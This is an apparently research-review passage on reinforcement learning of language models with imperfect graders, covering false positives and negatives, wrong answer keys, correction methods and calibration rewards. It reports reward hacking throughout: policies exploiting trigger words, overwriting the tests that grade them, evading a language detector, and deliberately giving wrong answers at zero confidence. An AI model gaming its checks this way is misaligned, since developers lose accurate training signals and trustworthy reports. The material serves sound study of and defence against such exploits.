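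This fits the effect of frequency in the phrase experiment. The untrained OLMo model got about 16% of sums right. If a phrase appears in 12.8% of answers, wrong answers containing it could make up as much as 44% of everything the grader accepts at the start. For a phrase that appears in 5.9% of answers, the limit is about 27%. Moya and colleagues found a similar divide in a small simulated problem. Correctness improved when h started at 0.1, rose and then fell when h started at 0.3, and fell from the outset when h started at 0.5. There is no reason to expect the same thresholds in a language model.

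They also tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which the last two digits were right and the beginning was wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were right. The experiment gives little evidence of how often such a large gap between acceptance and accuracy occurs in practice, because they had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were exploits.

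A developer watching only the reward would have seen a very successful run. Moya and colleagues prove that also logging every answer and weight update would not have helped, assuming nobody knows anything else about which answers are correct. Their proof compares two worlds with the same grader and the same policy. In one, every accepted answer is right, and in the other, some are wrong. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so the answers, rewards and weight updates follow the same distribution, and no monitor that relies on those records alone can distinguish the worlds. A person who reads the invented program output in the "python" run and checks the sum has knowledge about correctness that the log lacks.

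### Why false negatives are usually milder

If a grader's only errors are false negatives, every answer that earns a reward is right. To raise its reward, the policy has to give correct answers in a form the grader accepts, so it still has to learn the task. If the grader has an exploitable false positive, the policy can earn the full reward without ever being right.

In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a grader that rejected correct answers containing a displayed formula lowered the scores of Qwen and OLMo by only 0.4 and 0.5 points. Both models first stopped using displayed formulas, then learned at about the normal rate. An extreme version of the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Its false negative rate started close to 1 but fell quickly, and accuracy still climbed. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector by adding repetitive English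 words to its answers.

These workarounds show that "milder" refers only to accuracy. A model that answers English questions in Chinese has learned something its developers did not want. The policy can also learn a workaround only if it sometimes produces a form the grader accepts. If the grader rejects every right answer in some subject, all answers in that subject earn zero and the policy learns nothing about it.

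False negatives in ordinary graders moderately reduce the trained model's accuracy. Gupta and Joshi list a maths experiment in which final accuracy was 51.82% with a rule checker's natural false negatives and 54.46% when a small model corrected them.

Real graders can make both kinds of error, and their combined effect is hard to predict. When Egashira and colleagues combined the English-rejecting rule with the "Certainly" trigger, Qwen was only delayed, because its Chinese answers didn't contain the word. OLMo collapsed completely, although neither error alone had made it collapse.

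### Loopholes that nobody planted

The arithmetic experiments show the effects of exploitable errors, but not whether ordinary graders contain them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found one in a fully deterministic checker. The model sees a set of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the rule labels each train correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name without explaining what distinguishes them.

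Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model, one with this checker and one with a version that renames the trains before testing the rule, so that a list of names fails. With the original checker, a gap between the reward and genuine rule-finding opened partway through training and kept widening, while it stayed near zero with the renaming checker. Since only the checker differed, this is good evidence that the loophole caused the behaviour. The team also counted 498 such shortcuts in the answers of several released models, 458 of them on the harder half of the puzzles. If the same holds during training, exploits will be most common on problems where right answers are too rare for training to reinforce them over the exploits.

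Judge models are a particular risk. Several studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey report that policies trained against a judge model collapsed onto empty or formulaic outputs. Testing the judge on a fixed set of answers doesn't rule this out. Huang and colleagues found that some judges fine-tuned to grade more accurately were also easier for a policy to exploit during its training.

### Leaky tests that the policy did not exploit

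The original MBPP tests consistently accept certain wrong programs, so a policy could in principle learn to produce them. In July 2026, Zhang published an experiment testing whether this happens, with the main analysis fixed in advance. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps with either the original tests or the extended suite as the reward, using five seeds for each.

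The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. They ended 0.20 points behind on 292 held-out exercises, all scored with extended tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set beforehand.

Several findings suggest that the policy never learned to exploit the leak. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. In the exercise that leaked the most, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another, so the policy had not settled on a single wrong program that passed. Zhang ran two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth, although the result for one of them was too imprecise to rule out a modest rise.

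The policy did have an incentive to exploit the tests, because in about 12% of the groups where some program passed, every passing program failed the extended tests, and so all of the positive advantage went to wrong programs. The best explanation for why it didn't learn to do so may be that the bugs the tests missed had nothing in common. A bug that gets past three tests in one exercise is useless in the next, unlike "Certainly", which works on every sum.

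This is reassuring, but less so than the figure of 0.20 suggests. Training with either suite improved held-out accuracy by only about 2 to 3 points on MBPP and less than 2 on the other exercises, so a gap of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the total improvement. Only about half of the suspect programs were wrong, so the policy also received less reward for bad code than the 8.37 points suggest. The experiment shows that a small model did not exploit this leak within a few hundred steps, but a stronger policy or a longer run could give a different result.

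### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key is also a fixed, question-specific error, but it does more harm. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with some or all of the answer keys replaced by the model's own incorrect answers. Compared with training on clean keys, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of keys were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all were wrong.

A wrong answer key causes both false negatives and false positives. It rejects every correct answer to its question, so the FNR for that question is 1, and it accepts any wrong answer that matches the key. J for that question is therefore zero or negative. Leaky tests do less harm because they still accept correct programs.

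Gupta and Joshi class both the leaky tests and the wrong answer keys as errors that the policy cannot exploit, but that description fits the leaky tests better. With all keys wrong, the policy earned 149% more reward than with clean keys, because the keys were mistakes that it already tended to make. It clearly benefited from the errors, but it had no single trick that worked on every question, which may be why accuracy declined gradually and did not collapse.

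The model trained only on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. It still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per question, but with several attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower. Its outputs also became less varied. Training had apparently reinforced the model's existing habits without teaching it new ones. Keys consisting of random integers pushed accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, a much worse result that the study doesn't fully explain.

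These keys were artificial, so Zhu and Kang also looked at mistakes made by human annotators. They found that 372 of 600 training examples (62%) from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, needed correction. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. This is probably the best evidence on natural errors in answer keys, because the questions were the same in both training sets and the test set had been corrected separately.

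### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Plesner and colleagues conclude that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi point out that the two groups studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so errors tended to cancel out over repeated passes through the data. A wrong answer key pushes the model in the same direction every time. Zhu and Kang object to earlier work on random noise on related grounds, since rule-based graders are deterministic and repeat their mistakes.

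Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors don't represent a grader's persistent blind spots, and their results show why this matters. They also trained Qwen3 8B with two judge models that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best validation score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and it then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each judge had only one run, and the comparison doesn't prove that the policy was exploiting the weaker judge, but that judge was clearly not good enough in this case.

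Sorting results by kind of error does not resolve some of the disagreements between them. Differences in training set-up explain only part of the wide range of losses from random errors. It is also unclear whether leaky tests are safer than wrong keys. They should be, according to the argument from J, but Zhang's models improved so little that even a large proportional loss could have gone unnoticed. Nobody has compared the two errors on the same task with the same policy.

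It is hardest to predict whether a policy will find a loophole at all. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which eight models could overwrite the tests that graded them, and only two learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Most of the evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 training studies in their survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained anything larger than 32 billion parameters. A more capable policy produces a wider range of answers, so it may find triggers that these models never reached. But it also gets more answers right, so it has less to gain from an exploit. The existing experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

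## Reward designs for an unreliable grader

A developer who can't build a perfect grader can adjust the rewards for the grader's known error rates, have a second grader check some verdicts, repair the answer keys and tests, or use trusted grading for part of the run. Adjusting the rewards helps, at best, with errors that are roughly random. The defences that have worked against exploitable false positives all use information that the original grader lacks.

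### The backward correction

Under random errors, a right answer earns FPR + J on average and a wrong one earns FPR. Subtracting FPR and dividing by J undoes both changes:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With the example grader, an acceptance becomes (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.286 and a rejection becomes (0 − 0.1)/0.7 = −0.143. The averages are then

- right answers: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1
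- wrong answers: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0

A perfect grader would give these same rewards. Cai and colleagues call this method the backward correction. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula, which they adapt from Natarajan and colleagues' (2013) work on learning from mislabelled data. The method corrects only the average rewards, and a wrong answer that the grader accepts receives a reward of 1.286, which is higher than before the correction.

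Dividing by J also makes the reward more variable. For a right answer the variance is FNR × (1 − FNR)/J², or 0.33 for the example grader. For a grader with an FPR of 0.4 and an FNR of 0.5, J is 0.1, so an acceptance is worth 6 and a rejection −4. The variance for a right answer is then 25, although right and wrong answers still differ by only 1 on average. Averaging the noise down to the example grader's level would take about 77 times as many answers.

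A small J is also harder to measure. El Mansouri and colleagues' bound shows that about 1,800 right and 1,800 wrong answers are enough to estimate a J of 0.7 to within 10%, with 95% confidence. For a J of 0.1, the bound rises to about 88,000 of each.

### Why group normalization cancels the correction

As El Mansouri and colleagues point out, GRPO's normalized advantages stay the same if every reward in the group is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. The backward correction only shifts and scales the rewards in this way, so it leaves the advantages unchanged. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a study of GRPO on grade-school maths, relies on the same property of normalized advantages. In a group of eight with three acceptances, ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1.29 and −0.77. The corrected rewards of 1.286 and −0.143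 have a mean of 0.393 and a standard deviation of 0.692, so they give the same advantages.

The correction must therefore come after the normalization, or the normalization must change. El Mansouri and colleagues correct first and change the normalization, although Gupta and Joshi describe both published corrections as coming after it. In Dr. GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues subtract the mean and don't divide. In GRPO, they divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect grader's rewards would have, which they get by removing the variance that grading errors add. At p = 0.3, the example grader's corrected rewards have a variance of 0.437. Subtracting the 0.227 due to grading errors leaves 0.21, which is p(1 − p), the variance under a perfect grader.

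The table gives their Dr. GRPO results at the example grader's error rates.

| Model and task | Clean rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |

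In four of the five cases, the correction recovered between 36% and 44% of the lost accuracy. In the fifth, Llama-3.2-1B finished 5 points above its clean run, which undoing noise can't explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regularizer, but the result could also be due to chance.

They also tried real reward models, estimating the error rates from a fifth of the training data. The gains were 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 points on code. They created wrong answers for the estimate by altering numbers or inserting bugs in correct ones, so the measured FPR may not match the rate on a policy's own mistakes.

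El Mansouri and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO that applied the backward correction but still divided by the corrected rewards' own standard deviation, which should reproduce uncorrected training exactly. With one reward model, this version scored 72.8% and the uncorrected run 76.5%. Their theory predicts no difference, so the 3.7-point drop is probably variation between runs, though they treat it as support for the theory. The full correction's gain in the same test was smaller, at 2.7 points.

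### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues' forward correction reweights the updates so that their average points in the same direction as under a perfect grader, and it needs only the FNR. One set of weights with this property gives an accepted answer +FNR and a rejected one −(1 − FNR). For the example grader these are +0.2 and −0.8, and the averages are

- right answers: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0
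- wrong answers: 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7

Right answers get no push on average, and wrong ones get a downward push of J. Because probabilities sum to 1, lowering the probability of wrong answers raises that of right ones. The FPR affects only the size of the push, so the developer doesn't need to know it. The method doesn't divide by J, so the weights never exceed 1 in size. This may be why Cai and colleagues found the forward version more stable under heavy noise.

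To estimate the FNR during training, they send some of the rule's rejections, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi, to a small language model. The share of rejections that the model overturns must then be converted into an FNR. Suppose the example grader sees 1,000 answers, half of them right. It accepts 450 and rejects 550, of which 100 are right. If the developer assumes that every accepted answer is right, the estimated FNR is 100/(100 + 450), or 18%, close to the true 20%. With only 100 right answers in 1,000, the same method gives 20/(20 + 170), or 11%, because most of the accepted answers are wrong. Maths rules accept few wrong answers, so this error should be small for them.

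Gupta and Joshi report that when answers were artificially rejected depending on their format, training scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real graders, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points, which is a better guide to what a developer can expect.

The method fails on wrong answer keys. When Zhu and Kang trained with half of the keys wrong, the forward correction did about as well as plain GRPO and scored more than 3 points below clean training on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi report that it failed even when given the true noise rates. Those rates describe the average question, but a question with a wrong key has a J of zero or below, so its rewards would need the opposite sign. A developer who could identify those questions could fix their keys instead.

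### Is it just a higher learning rate?

Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as "effectively a change in learning rate". This is almost exactly true of the backward correction for Dr. GRPO with one pair of error rates. Subtracting the group mean removes the FPR term and leaves each answer with its uncorrected advantage divided by J. With the example grader, this multiplies the reward part of the update by 1.43.

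The correction doesn't scale the KL penalty, so the penalty becomes relatively weaker, as if El Mansouri and colleagues had lowered its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.007. They also used AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels any constant factor in them. In theory, the correction should have changed very little in their Dr. GRPO runs. Yet with artificial noise it raised accuracy in all 16 of their main Dr. GRPO comparisons and in 11 of 12 shorter ones that varied the clipping, which is hard to attribute to chance. They don't report an uncorrected run with a retuned learning rate and KL penalty, which would help explain the gains.

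The GRPO version has an effect that no single learning rate could reproduce. Because its divisor depends on accuracy, it multiplies the average update for the example grader by 1.44 on questions with p = 0.3 and by 2.78 on questions with p = 0.95.

Neither version improves the signal-to-noise ratio. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* distinguishes two possible effects of random errors: smaller average updates and more erratic updates. Rescaling corrects only the average size. A value model, a second network trained to predict the reward, might make updates less erratic by smoothing over random errors. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) report in *VRPO* that strengthening the value model beat both PPO and GRPO on dialogue, maths and science questions. However, a value model would also learn to predict high rewards for whatever the grader consistently rewards, so it would not obviously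 protect against systematic errors.

### Learning only from rejections

If a grader never rejects a right answer, the forward weights become 0 for an acceptance and −1 for a rejection, so the policy learns from rejections alone. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from graders whose rejections are trustworthy but whose acceptances aren't, and arrives at a similar design. For example, a program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes may be wrong too. On the programming benchmark TACO, 64.5% of the programs by Qwen3-4B that passed the public tests were wrong. When the same model looked for errors in its own olympiad maths answers, about 96% of its rejections were justified, but it caught only 12.5% of the wrong answers, which puts J at about 0.12.

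Their method, NOPO, pushes down each rejected answer with a strength proportional to

a × 2 / (1 + (π_ref/π)^β)

where a is the share of the group that the grader accepted, π is the answer's current probability, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a setting. The push fades once the policy has made the answer much less likely than the reference model does. It is zero when the whole group fails, because such a group gives no hint of where the probability should go instead.

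Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-4B solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts when trained with NOPO, compared with 48.9% with GRPO. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 52.1% and 48.3%. This measure favours varied answers, which NOPO should help to preserve because it never directly reinforces accepted answers, so the gain on a single attempt could be smaller. Making rejected answers less likely also makes wrongly accepted ones more likely, so NOPO should slow the spread of an exploit but cannot remove one.

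### Second opinions

Another approach is to improve the grader's verdicts. *TinyV* uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck only the answers that a rule rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this raises accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues' hybrid also uses a model to recheck answers that a rule rejects. It adds 2.3 points and increases training time by 25.7%.

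Neither design can remove the rule's false positives, and the second grader adds mistakes of its own. The table shows the effect for the example grader, assuming that the two graders err independently. The accurate second grader has an FPR of 0.05 and an FNR of 0.1. The lenient one has an FPR of 0.336 and an FNR of 0.162, the rates that Cai and colleagues measured for the model grader on MATH-500.

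| Design | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example grader alone | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Accurate grader rechecks rejections | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Accurate grader rechecks acceptances | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Lenient grader rechecks rejections | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Lenient grader rechecks acceptances | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

Adding a lenient second grader makes this grader worse. With an FNR of 0.1, rechecking its rejections raises J only if the second grader accepts fewer than 20% of the wrong answers it sees. Gupta and Joshi note that *TinyV* doesn't report its model's FPR. *TinyV*'s gains suggest that the rate was low enough in those runs.

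The choice of which verdicts a second grader rechecks matters more when the policy exploits grading errors. The policy needs to fool only one of the graders if the second rechecks rejections, but both if it rechecks acceptances. Rechecking rejections suits rule-based maths graders, which mostly err by being too strict. Rechecking acceptances makes more sense for test suites that accept bad programs.

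A more accurate grader may not make a much better reward. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, which is far more accurate than a standard maths rule but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also describe attempts to make judge models harder to fool. Li, Wu and Liu searched for tokens that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Average false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a fresh search found new tokens that made the fine-tuned judge accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers.

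### Repairing keys and tests

The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for wrong answer keys was to correct them. Zhu and Kang show how much work this takes. For their database questions, one researcher proposed a correction, a second checked it independently, and another settled disagreements. They did this for all 600 questions in one set, and correcting that set improved accuracy in all five models.

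For maths, they used GPT-5 Pro to list every acceptable answer to each question, then used a rule and a GPT-5 judge to compare answers with the list. They checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, added any mistakes to its instructions and repeated the check. The last sample of 100 contained no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3%. They built this pipeline to remove correct labels from a set of supposedly wrong ones, where a mistaken deletion does no harm. A pipeline for repairing answer keys would need to be more accurate, because its mistakes would directly affect the training rewards.

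Tests can take little work to repair if the developer knows which ones are faulty. In Zhang's leaky-test study, sampling 16 programs per exercise before training was enough to predict which exercises would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these false positives. But the leaks hadn't measurably harmed the trained model, so the repairs could recover little accuracy.

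New tests can also reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models rejected the reference solution. An automated loop that ran its repairs in a container fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. Running each new test against a known correct solution is therefore a minimum check.

### Trusted grading for part of the run

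Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty arithmetic graders with a perfect one. For the errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect grader once every 10 steps was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the error that had caused a collapse, using it that often only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, which satisfied both graders. The faulty grader then accepted everything, so its steps had no effect and the policy learned only from the perfect grader's steps. This explains why occasional access to the perfect grader can get training past a plateau. It can't reverse a collapse, because there the faulty grader's steps reinforce wrong answers and outnumber the perfect grader's steps nine to one.

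Moya and colleagues prove that some outside information of this kind is necessary. The same training records can fit different accounts of which accepted answers are wrong, and an update that reduces wrong acceptances if one account is true can reduce right answers if another is. No method that relies on those records alone, including a KL penalty, can therefore guarantee fewer wrong acceptances without losing right answers.

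Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers and use the results to correct each update. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the effect of the faulty reward. In their language-model experiment, reward had risen while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend. Their audits find wrong answers that the grader accepted, while Cai and colleagues audit rejections to find correct answers that it rejected. A developer who is unsure which error dominates would need to sample both accepted and rejected answers.

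A developer who already knows what an exploit looks like can get the extra information from the policy's internal activations. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Wu and Tang used contrasting pairs of sentences to find a direction in those activations that tracked shortcut-taking, then reduced the advantage of answers that scored high on it. The share of answers that cheated by overwriting the evaluator fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, but accuracy on the coding problems rose only from 1.2% to 12.0%.

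### Precision or J?

Gupta and Joshi point to conflicting advice on choosing a grader. Plesner and colleagues recommend prioritizing precision, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximizing J. The table compares the example grader with a stricter one that accepts only 1% of wrong answers but rejects 40% of right ones (J = 0.59). It lists each grader's precision and the gap in average advantage, J/σ.

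| p | Precision, strict | Precision, example | J/σ, strict | J/σ, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 47% | 2.33 | 1.86 |
| 0.3 | 96% | 77% | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 89% | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 98.6% | 1.18 | 1.58 |

The formula, which seems to favor precision for a weak policy and J for a strong one, assumes large groups. With groups of eight at p = 0.1, the strict grader accepts nothing in 56% of them, compared with 23% for the example grader. The average over all possible groups is 1.42 for the strict grader and 1.51 for the example grader, and the example grader also has the higher average at the other three accuracies. For random errors and groups of this size, J is a better guide than precision.

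One experiment at equal J gives some support for favoring precision. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% across six benchmarks and three seeds after clean training, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives. This agrees with Rad and colleagues' finding that false positives do more harm. But J/σ predicts the reverse once a policy is usually right, so the result may not hold on easier problems.

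How much a low FPR matters also depends on the training algorithm. Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL) gives the most weight to successes on questions where they are rare. In *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford student project, Budianu and Bejar point out that a single wrongly accepted answer to a hard question then gets the largest possible weight, so a low FPR matters more with an algorithm like this.

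The better argument for precision is that a policy may be able to exploit false positives to earn reward for wrong answers, which it can't do with false negatives. But high precision at the start doesn't rule out a collapse. The "python" trigger accepted few answers before training and still caused one. Rad and colleagues advise measuring J early. It is sensible to measure it separately for each type of question, and again on the policy's new answers during training. If two graders have a similar J, the one with fewer false positives is safer.

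### Which design for which error

The table lists the errors each design has handled in experiments. Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

| Design | Errors it has handled | Failures and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | Random errors; some real reward models | Noisy when J is small; the source of the gains is unclear |
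| Forward correction | Random errors; format-dependent rejections; real maths graders | No help with wrong keys; no test against exploits |
| Learning only from rejections (NOPO) | False positives from public tests, partial checks and self-grading | No test against a planted exploit |
| Second grader rechecks rejections | False negatives of maths rules | Adds the second grader's false positives |
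| Fine-tuning a judge on known tricks | The tricks already found | New tricks still work |
| Re-verified answer keys | Wrong keys | Labour; covers only the questions checked |
| Repaired tests | Known leaks and exploits | New tests may reject right answers; little evidence of better trained models |
| Perfect grader on some steps | Plateaus (every 10 steps); collapse (every 2 steps) | The trigger usually persists |
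| Audits of accepted answers | An exploit in one small language model | Needs true labels throughout training |
| Penalizing a known shortcut direction | Overwriting the evaluator, in part | Needs access to activations and a known exploit |

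## Rewarding calibrated confidence when answers can be checked

Rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, even when the grader is perfect. A model with a 5% chance of recalling an obscure date earns 0.05 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting that it doesn't know, so guessing earns more on average whenever the probability p of being right is above zero. If the model also states a confidence c, c doesn't affect the reward, so a lucky guess stated with certainty earns as much as a careful derivation.

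Making the reward depend on the model's stated confidence c can fix this, often with little loss of accuracy, but some plausible reward formulas encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. The theory assumes that the grader is right. If the grader makes mistakes, the model learns to predict the grader's verdict rather than the truth.

### Calibration and informativeness

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence c, a share c is right. This is a narrower requirement than honesty. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from perfect calibration. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, usually ten bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 50% confidence, of which 22 are right.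 The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

A low ECE doesn't make the confidences useful. Suppose two models both get 60% of questions right. The first states 60% confidence every time. The second states 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, and its accuracy on each half matches. Both have an ECE of 0, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to check.

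A separate measure, AUROC, captures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The first model scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and the second scores about 0.81.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a number. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. One example is the Brier score, (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Its expected value is

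p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c²
= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero only when c = p. The Brier score is therefore proper.

The second term also makes the score depend on how informative the stated confidence is. The model that always states 60% has an average Brier score of 0.24, and the one that separates its strong answers from its weak ones has 0.15.

The log score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(c) for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Unlike the Brier penalty, it has no upper limit, so a single wrong answer stated with near-certainty can be penalized by any amount.

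### Adding a reward for being right

The simplest reward is the negative Brier score, but a model can maximize it by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. This works because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. If it accurately states the probability p that its answer is correct, its expected penalty is p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is sure to be wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

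Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), keeps the reward for correctness and subtracts the Brier score:

reward = y − (c − y)²

A right answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one earns −c². The expected reward is

p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, the best confidence to state is still c = p, and the expected reward is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.25 on average if the model states 50% confidence, but only 0.09 if it states 90%.

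### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR works because the correctness reward is just large enough to outweigh the calibration penalty. If the log score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 + ln(0.5) = −0.193 on average when the model states its true confidence. The model would earn more, about 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0.

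Doubling the Brier penalty has a similar effect. The expected reward at c = p becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is −0.12 at p = 0.3. The table shows the expected reward for stating the true probability under each formula. Under all three, a deliberately wrong answer stated with near-zero confidence earns about 0.

| p | RLCR | Correctness plus log score | Correctness plus doubled Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
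| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour confidence reward hacking. It raises the expected reward on any question where p is below about 0.65 with the log version, or below 0.5 with the doubled Brier penalty.

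They also work out which rewards are safe. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one, both with continuous slopes f′ and g′. A reward gives no incentive for this kind of hacking if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. For every c, c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0. A small change in stated confidence then gains nothing on average when c is the true probability.
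2. As c rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. As c approaches 0, f is at least as large as g.

The first two conditions make stating the true probability a best choice, and the third makes it worthwhile to try to answer correctly. If a model states c = p, its expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so answers more likely to be correct earn more on average as long as f exceeds g. The second condition makes this gap smallest near c = 0, so we only need to check that f exceeds g there.

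RLCR only just meets the third condition, because f and g both approach 0. The doubled Brier penalty fails it, because f approaches −1 while g approaches 0. The log score also fails, because f falls without limit. An ordinary right-or-wrong reward meets all three conditions, but only weakly, because the reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence. If f always increases and g always decreases, the true probability is the only best confidence to state.

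Tan and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Dr. GRPO on maths and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In a modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two paragraphs at random, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard |
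|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness plus shrunken log score | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

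The modified HotpotQA results fit the theory well. With the doubled Brier penalty, models lost about 16% of their right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, where giving up more often earns the higher reward. The log version, which has a higher break-even point, did more damage. Some of the hacked models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This is reasonable when a question has no evidence, but the developer never chose the point at which the model gives up, and a model that stops attempting hard questions also stops learning from them.

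Models don't always act on this incentive. On BigMath, the doubled penalty hardly reduced accuracy even on hard questions, where the model was right less than a third of the time. Damani and colleagues also trained with the log version on HotpotQA. Accuracy was modestly lower than with RLCR (59.5% versus 62.1%), and they saw no sign of hacking. They did see a collapse on a toy task of guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution, but the prompt explicitly offered an invalid answer with a confidence of 0, which made the exploit easy to find. Tan and colleagues leave open what determines when hacking occurs.

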